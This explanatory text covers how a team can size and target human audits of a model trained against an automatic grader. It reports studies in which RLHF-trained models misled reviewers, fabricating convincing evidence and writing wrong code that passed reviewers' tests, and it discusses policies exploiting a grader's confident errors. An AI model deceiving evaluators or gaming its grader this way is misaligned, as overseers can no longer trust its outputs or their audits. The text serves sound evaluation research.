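Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied whether training can cause such mistakes. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, optimizes a model against an automatic reward that imitates human judgement. The researchers used it to train one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

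| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

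Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. The reviewers' carelessness does not seem to explain the results, because they used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. On the questions, the trained model fabricated more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests the reviewers wrote.

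The programming task shows why a grader's high correlation with human verdicts offers no protection. The training reward, which checked whether a program passed its two simplest tests, had a correlation of 0.59 with the human verdicts, compared with only 0.49 for actual correctness. By the usual formula, the tuned efficiency factor would be 1.53 for the two simple tests and only 1.32 for a perfect test of correctness. A team choosing its grader by the number of human labels it saves would therefore prefer the simple tests, which save more labels because they share more of the reviewers' mistakes.

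The size of the effect is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and reran one of its three experiments. They found that the code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models did not see the passages. The policy could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it could gain reward only by being persuasive. Wen's team told Chandna's team that the limited information was part of the design, although the original paper does not mention it.

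Accuracy in the rerun, which used full passages, a newer model and other changes, rose from 49% to 72% during training. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened passages therefore explain much of the failure to learn, but they cannot fully explain why the original policy got worse. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment, where the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

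The criticism makes Wen's figures a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. But the reviewers still approved more outputs from policies that were hardly more accurate, and an audit of those policies would have reported the higher approval correctly. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a simulated marketplace. After RLHF, satisfaction rose, with more than 80% of responses receiving the top rating, but all four kinds of misleading language the study tracked also became more frequent. On political questions, vague "weasel words" increased by 9.8%. These results don't measure how many people formed false beliefs.

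To measure correctness, a team needs verdicts from people who can establish it, such as specialists with enough time and the source documents. The team can then treat ordinary reviewers' quick verdicts as another kind of automatic grade and correct them with a random sample of specialist verdicts. At the correlation of 0.49 in Wen's programming data, the quick verdicts would have an efficiency factor of about 1.3 and would replace only about a quarter of the specialist reviews.

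## Setting the size of the human audit as the grader degrades

To plan a fresh audit, the team first decides how precise the estimate must be. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so a half-width of h requires a variance of h²/1.96². With a very large pool of grades, the tuned estimate has a variance of σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n. Setting the two equal gives

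n = 1.96² × σ_Y² × (1 − ρ²) / h²

The table applies this to the three-stage pass/fail example with a half-width of three percentage points.

| Human verdicts needed for ±3 points | Before | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only estimate | 1,025 | 897 | 897 |
| Tuned estimate, very large pool of grades | 379 | 738 | 883 |
| Tuned estimate, 5,000 grades | 435 | 763 | 885 |

If the team kept collecting 379 verdicts at every checkpoint, its interval would widen to ±4.2 points midway and ±4.6 late in training.

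The last row assumes that the team draws its audit from the 5,000 graded outputs. The variance is then

σ_Y² × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

which is the formula behind the two-stage design that Kim proposes. Human verdicts reduce the first term and automatic grades reduce the second. A limited pool therefore matters most when the grader is good. It adds 56 verdicts to the audit before training but only two late in training.

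A small pool of predictions can greatly limit the savings in labels. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) planned a study of the shares of two cell types in the pancreas. Without predictions, the study needed 785 expert labels. A predictor with a ρ² of 0.98 would cut that to about 16 if predictions were unlimited, but with predictions for only 500 cells, the study still needed 306. In their simulations, the benefit of extra predictions levelled off once predictions outnumbered labels by about 10 or 20 to one.

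The same paper also covers tests for detecting a change. An interval of ±3 points is too wide to reliably detect a three-point drop in approval. To have an 80% chance of detecting one, the team must replace 1.96 in the formula with 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, which roughly doubles every figure in the table. The audit would then need about 1,500 verdicts midway through training.

Comparing two checkpoints takes even more verdicts because both estimates contain sampling error. To measure the difference between the midway and late policies to within three points, the team would need 1,621 verdicts for each policy with the grader and 1,793 without it. Using the same prompts for both policies helps far more than the grader does. If people gave the two policies different verdicts on 20% of prompts, 854 prompts would be enough without any automatic grades. The grades could reduce that number further, but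 only to the extent that differences between the two policies' grades correlate with differences between their verdicts.

When failures are rare, even a grader that ranks outputs well may save few human labels. Chen, Guo and Li tested this on skin images, 1.8% of which showed melanoma. Their best classifier gave a melanoma image a higher score than a harmless one 83% of the time. But using it only reduced the labels needed to detect a one-point change in prevalence from 1,334 to 1,296, because ρ² was below 0.05.

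### How many grades to buy

So far the grades have been free. Let c_h be the cost of a human verdict and c_g the cost of an automatic grade, so that the evaluation costs nc_h + Nc_g. Doubling both n and N halves the variance and doubles the cost, so the product of the two depends only on the ratio n/N:

variance × cost = σ_Y² × [(1 − ρ²)c_h + ρ²c_g + (1 − ρ²)c_g × N/n + ρ²c_h × n/N]

The first two terms in the brackets are fixed. The sum of the last two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

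n/N = √((c_g/c_h) × (1 − ρ²)/ρ²)

A less accurate grader therefore calls for a larger share of human verdicts. Writing r for √(c_g/c_h), the product at this ratio is σ_Y²c_h(√(1 − ρ²) + rρ)². For a human-only audit it is σ_Y²c_h. The grader saves money only if √(1 − ρ²) + rρ is less than 1, which for a positive correlation means

ρ > 2r/(1 + r²)

| Cost of one human verdict | Break-even ρ | Saving before training | Saving midway | Saving late |
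|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 grades | 0.57 | 26% | none | none |
| 100 grades | 0.20 | 53% | 10% | none |
| 1,000 grades | 0.06 | 60% | 15% | 1% |
| Grades are free | 0 | 63% | 18% | 2% |

When a human verdict costs as much as 100 automatic grades, the cheapest mix that gives a precision of ±3 points is about 430 verdicts and 5,600 grades before training. Midway through training, the cheapest mix is about 770 verdicts and 3,600 grades. The team should therefore buy fewer grades and more verdicts as the grader deteriorates.

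When a verdict costs at least as much as 100 grades, the break-even point is well below Arawjo's lower limit for a usable judge, a ρ² of 0.2 (a correlation of 0.45). At that limit, the grader would cut costs by 12% if a verdict cost as much as 100 grades, but it would not pay for itself if a verdict cost only as much as 10. With fewer than about 50 verdicts, however, the error in estimating the weight matters more than the price of grades. Cross-fitted tuning then needs a correlation above 0.20, by the normal-data formula in *No Free Lunch*.

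*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also uses token counts and current prices to calculate when model-assisted auditing becomes worthwhile. Its analysis assumes the automatic verifier's behavior doesn't change. Training a policy against its grader may violate that assumption, so the team needs to repeat the break-even calculation at each checkpoint.

### A rule that penalizes offsets

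Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, tackle the same budgeting problem with a different sampling scheme. Their method grades every output and decides at random, output by output, whether to buy a human verdict as well. If the chance of an audit is π, the method multiplies each audited difference Y − F by 1/π, so that each audited output also stands in for similar outputs that nobody audited. With the same chance for every output, the best value is

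π = √((c_g/c_h) × MSE/(σ_Y² − MSE))

The grader's mean squared error (MSE) is the average of (Y − F)². If the MSE is at least c_h/(c_h + c_g) times σ_Y², the method sends every output to a person.

Unlike the correlation, MSE includes any offset, because under this sampling scheme the number of audited outputs varies by chance but the method always divides by the expected number. If it happens to audit 10% more outputs than expected, it subtracts 10% too much of the offset. This cannot happen with a fixed audit size.

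In the earlier example of even inflation, the human scores had a variance of 4 and the original grades had an MSE of 0.8. Adding two points to every grade raises the MSE to 4.8, so the team would have to have people score everything. Yet a fixed-size audit with the same inflated grades would still have an efficiency factor of 5.

The midway pass/fail grader has the same problem. For pass/fail grades, MSE is the disagreement rate, which is 0.224 midway. This exceeds the σ_Y² of 0.21, so under the rule, people would judge every output, even though a tuned estimate with free grades needs 18% fewer human verdicts than a human-only one.

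Rescaling the grades first solves this. If the team regresses verdicts on grades and replaces each grade with its predicted verdict, MSE becomes σ_Y²(1 − ρ²), and the rule becomes the n/N formula above. Midway, if a verdict costs as much as 100 grades, the team would audit 22% of graded outputs instead of all of them. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues recalibrated the grades before sampling in their experiments and applied power tuning afterwards, so this weakness affected their results less than the formula alone suggests.

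### Auditing where the grader is likely to be wrong

A random audit uses many human verdicts on outputs that the grader already judges correctly. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) cites this as the reason for active sampling, which directs human effort to the outputs the grader is most likely to misjudge.

Let u be the expected squared error of the grader on a particular output. Auditing that output with probability π contributes about u/π to the variance and adds π to the expected number of audits. The best trade-off makes π proportional to √u, so an output with four times the expected squared error should have twice the chance of an audit. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues prove that the optimal rule takes this form, with π capped at 1 for outputs where the grader is least reliable. If u is the same for every output,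 the rule reduces to random sampling at the rate given above.

They tested it by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in 1,073 Chatbot Arena comparisons. Gemini 1.5 Flash supplied the expensive verdicts, judging each comparison ten times, so the experiment involved no new human labels. The cheap grader was a smaller model, Gemma-3 4B, trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. They set the sampling rates using comparisons between other models. To reduce the typical error to five percentage points, active sampling needed about 40% of the budget required with Gemini's verdicts alone.

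A second dataset did have human verdicts on whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a cited document. The researchers had no related data from which to set the sampling rates, so they first collected labels for 200 examples. Both random and active sampling then improved on human labels alone, but active sampling was only slightly better than random. Active sampling did much better when the researchers gave it the grader's true errors, so the grader's poor estimates of its own uncertainty had limited the gains.

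### Dividing the audit into groups

A simpler form of targeting divides the outputs into groups and fixes the number of audits in each. Fisch and colleagues show that the number of verdicts in a group should be proportional to

(group's share of outputs) × (standard deviation of Y − λF within the group)

Each group can have its own weight λ. Because the team fixes the number of audits, any offset within a group cancels out, as it does in an ordinary audit.

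Fisch and colleagues prove that, in large samples, dividing the sample in proportion to group size helps even without targeting. For any common weight, the variance is lower than without groups, unless all groups have the same average verdict and the same average grade, in which case it is the same.

Tests of the method used three datasets, each divided into ten groups by the grader's score. For summaries in the Seahorse dataset, the method with 300 human labels gave about the same precision as 600 human labels without a grader. At best, ordinary power tuning narrowed the human-only interval by about 10% on this dataset, and grouping increased the reduction to about 20%. Some of the improvement came from using the grader's confidence to decide how many labels each group got. Miscalibrated confidence would make this allocation less efficient but would not invalidate the intervals in large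 samples.

The savings from uneven sampling are often modest. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items, where ρ² is 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. Matching the precision of 200 human reviews takes 33 reviews in the first group and 61 in the second, or 94 in total. By the same formula, auditing both groups at the same rate would take about 102. A badly chosen split, with 150 reviews in the first group and 45 in the second, would take 195 for the same precision. Across the cases Kim compared, the best split saved up to 12.9% when ρ² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

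Grouping outputs by a feature that the grader over-rewards, as suggested earlier for uneven inflation, has another advantage over grouping by the grader's confidence. A feature such as length is visible in every output, so the team does not have to rely on the grader's confidence to indicate where its scores are wrong.

### Errors the grader makes confidently

Using the grader's confidence to choose which outputs to audit is risky after optimization. If training rewards outputs that the grader confidently passes, the policy's bad answers may end up among the outputs the team audits least. Each confident error the team does find then gets a large weight because of the 1/π multiplier.

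Suppose the grader in the three-stage example is confident about 80% of outputs and unsure about the other 20%. Before training, it is wrong on 1% of the confident group and 46% of the unsure group, which gives the overall disagreement rate of 10%. Midway through training, the policy has learned to write bad answers that the grader confidently passes. The grader's error rate is still 46% on the unsure group, but it has risen to 16.5% on the confident group, which raises the overall disagreement rate to 22.4%.

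The team has 5,000 graded outputs and can collect about 200 human verdicts. The next table compares a random audit, an audit that follows the square-root rule using error rates from before training, and an even mixture of the two. The last two columns show how many human verdicts would be needed to get the same precision without the grader. All three plans give the grades full weight.

| Audit plan | Chance of audit, grader confident | Chance of audit, grader unsure | Before | Midway |
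|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 4.0% | 455 | 188 |
| Targeted | 1.9% | 12.6% | 921 | 134 |
| Half random, half targeted | 2.9% | 8.3% | 788 | 187 |

Before training, targeting doubles the effective sample size. Midway through training, it makes the audit less precise than 200 human verdicts without a grader, because the correction gives each confident grader error a weight of 54. The mixture keeps most of the benefit before training and is almost as precise as the random audit midway. Power tuning would increase all three midway effective sample sizes, raising the random audit's to about 240.

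The targeted estimate is still unbiased because every output has a known chance of being audited. But its interval may be misleading when confident errors are rare. The targeted plan audits about 74 confident outputs, compared with 160 in the random plan. If an exploit affected 1% of confident outputs, the targeted audit would miss it about 48% of the time, compared with about 20% for the random audit.

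Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found the same weakness in graders that nobody had optimized against. They estimated approval of a presidential candidate's messaging from survey data, using a predictor trained on too few examples. Active sampling was less precise than random sampling, and its precision varied much more between trials. When they used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose which texts people would label, active sampling often produced wide intervals because the model was overconfident.

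They remedy this by mixing the targeted rates with a uniform rate. They estimate the grader's errors from an initial batch of labels, then choose the mixture that performs best if those estimates are wrong by up to a set amount. In tests on survey, census and text data, the mixture was essentially never worse than either random or active sampling. With few initial labels, it moved close to random sampling. None of these tests involved a policy trained against the predictor, and the guarantee holds only in large samples.

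Li and colleagues recommend a geometric mixture of the targeted and uniform rates, which multiplies powers of the two, because it did best on the survey data. But it can leave some rates very low. If the targeted rate for an output is 0.01% and the uniform rate is 4%, an even geometric mixture gives about 0.2% before rescaling to the budget, for a multiplier of 500. An ordinary average gives about 2% and a multiplier of 50. A team that suspects its optimized policy exploits confident errors should prefer the ordinary average, because it guarantees every output a minimum chance of an audit.

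That minimum depends on how much the team trusts the confidence scores. For pass/fail grades, an audited difference can't exceed 1, so with a minimum rate of 2%, one verdict can move an estimate based on 5,000 outputs by at most one percentage point. With a minimum of 0.1%, one verdict could move it by 20 points.

### Auditing a checkpoint

All of these formulas depend on ρ, which the team has to measure again whenever the policy changes. For each checkpoint, a reasonable procedure is:

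1. Freeze the policy and grade a random pool of its outputs, using prompts that played no part in training. Then collect human verdicts on a fresh random pilot of about 100 outputs.
2. Calculate the correlation in the pilot and a 95% interval for it.
3. If the lower end of the interval is above the break-even correlation, use that lower end to set the audit size. Otherwise, plan a human-only audit.
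4. Collect the remaining verdicts at random, or by group with a minimum rate everywhere, and only then estimate approval.

The pilot verdicts count towards the audit because they also come from a random sample of the policy's outputs. The team should set the audit's size using only the correlation and the spread of the verdicts. If it also considers how good the approval rate looks, it risks the stopping errors described in the previous section.

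The usual interval for a correlation comes from Fisher's approximation. The team converts the measured ρ to

z = ½ × ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts both ends back to correlations. For a measured correlation of 0.42 in a pilot of 100, z is 0.448 and the margin is 0.199, so the interval runs from 0.24 to 0.57. The next table assumes that each pilot happens to measure the true correlation exactly and that a verdict costs 100 grades. The audit sizes are for ±3 points with a very large pool.

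| | Before | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured ρ | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 95% interval for ρ | 0.71 to 0.86 | 0.24 to 0.57 | −0.07 to 0.31 |
| Audit size using the measured ρ | 379 | 738 | 883 |
| Audit size under the procedure | 511 | 843 | 897, human-only |

Fisher's approximation assumes normally distributed data, so it is rough for pass/fail grades. With the midway grader, a pilot of 100 would contain only about ten outputs that the grader marked as failing, and the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the table shows.

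Using the lower end of the pilot's interval for ρ² guards against an overestimate. Kim warns that if a pilot overstates ρ², the audit will be too small and the final estimate's interval wider than planned, and recommends planning with a conservatively low value. This matters most for good graders. Before training, if the team planned with the measured ρ² of 0.79 and the true value was 0.71, the final interval would be ±3.5 points instead of ±3. Midway through training, planning with 0.42 when the true value was 0.24 would widen it only to ±3.2.

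Reusing the correlation from before training is a much larger mistake. The team would collect 332 verdicts midway through training and get an interval of ±4.5 points. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues got good results by setting their sampling rates from other models' data, but none of the models in that experiment had been trained against the grader.

The pilot also has to supply σ_Y², which is b(1 − b) for pass/fail verdicts. A cautious team can use 0.25, the largest possible value. At 70% approval, this makes the audit 19% larger than necessary.

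A smaller pilot costs less but may not have enough data to show that the grader is worth using. With 50 verdicts and a measured correlation of 0.42, the lower end of the confidence interval would be 0.16. This is below the break-even point of 0.20, so the procedure would result in a human-only audit.

Choosing the wrong audit near the break-even point costs little. Late in training, the best combination of verdicts and grades costs only about 1% more than a human-only audit. If the true correlation were 0.31, at the top of the pilot's interval, choosing the human-only audit would forgo a saving of about 4%. The break-even rule applies only to grades the team hasn't bought yet. The team can still include grades it has already paid for in a tuned estimate, since estimating the weight adds very little error in an audit of about 900.

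### More verdicts or a new grader

When a pilot shows that the grader has deteriorated, the team can buy more human verdicts or switch to a grader that the policy has not trained against. Suppose a new grader passes 90% of the midway policy's good answers and rejects 90% of its bad ones. Its correlation with the human verdicts would be 0.77, and an audit accurate to within three points would need 360 human verdicts instead of 738. Saving 378 verdicts at the first such checkpoint would make the new grader worth up to their price, and more if the team used it repeatedly. Late in training, it would save 523 verdicts per audit.

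The new grader could be the better choice even if it were considerably more expensive to run. Suppose a human verdict costs as much as 100 grades from the old grader or 10 from the new one. The cheapest midway audit then costs 77% as much as a human-only audit if it uses the new grader, and 90% as much if it uses the old one.

The team can test a new grader without extra human labels by running it on the pilot outputs, which already have human verdicts, and calculating its correlation with those verdicts. If the team tries several graders on the same 100 outputs and keeps the best, however, it should measure that grader's correlation again on new verdicts before setting the audit size, for the same reason that a winning checkpoint needs a fresh audit.

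A grader that was not used in training may still make the same mistakes as the one that was. If both favour long, confident answers, a policy that learned to write them for the first grader will also get scores that are too high from the second. A large panel of judges does not necessarily help. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work showing that when judges make correlated errors, a large panel can be worth only a few independent votes.

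Evidence from actual training runs is limited. In the factual-question experiment by Yang and colleagues, the judge used in training did not deteriorate, so the results for the other judges cannot show whether a new judge would help after the old one had failed.

The team can keep the old grader and predict human verdicts from both grades together. If the two graders' errors are independent among good answers and among bad ones, this would reduce the midway audit from 360 verdicts to 330. Outputs that the old grader passes and the new one fails are also worth auditing more heavily, since they are likely to include exploited answers.

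The new grader may degrade in the same way if the team adds it to the training reward or uses it to pick the best of many samples. The team can avoid this by keeping one grader solely for evaluation, but then the policy can't learn from that grader.
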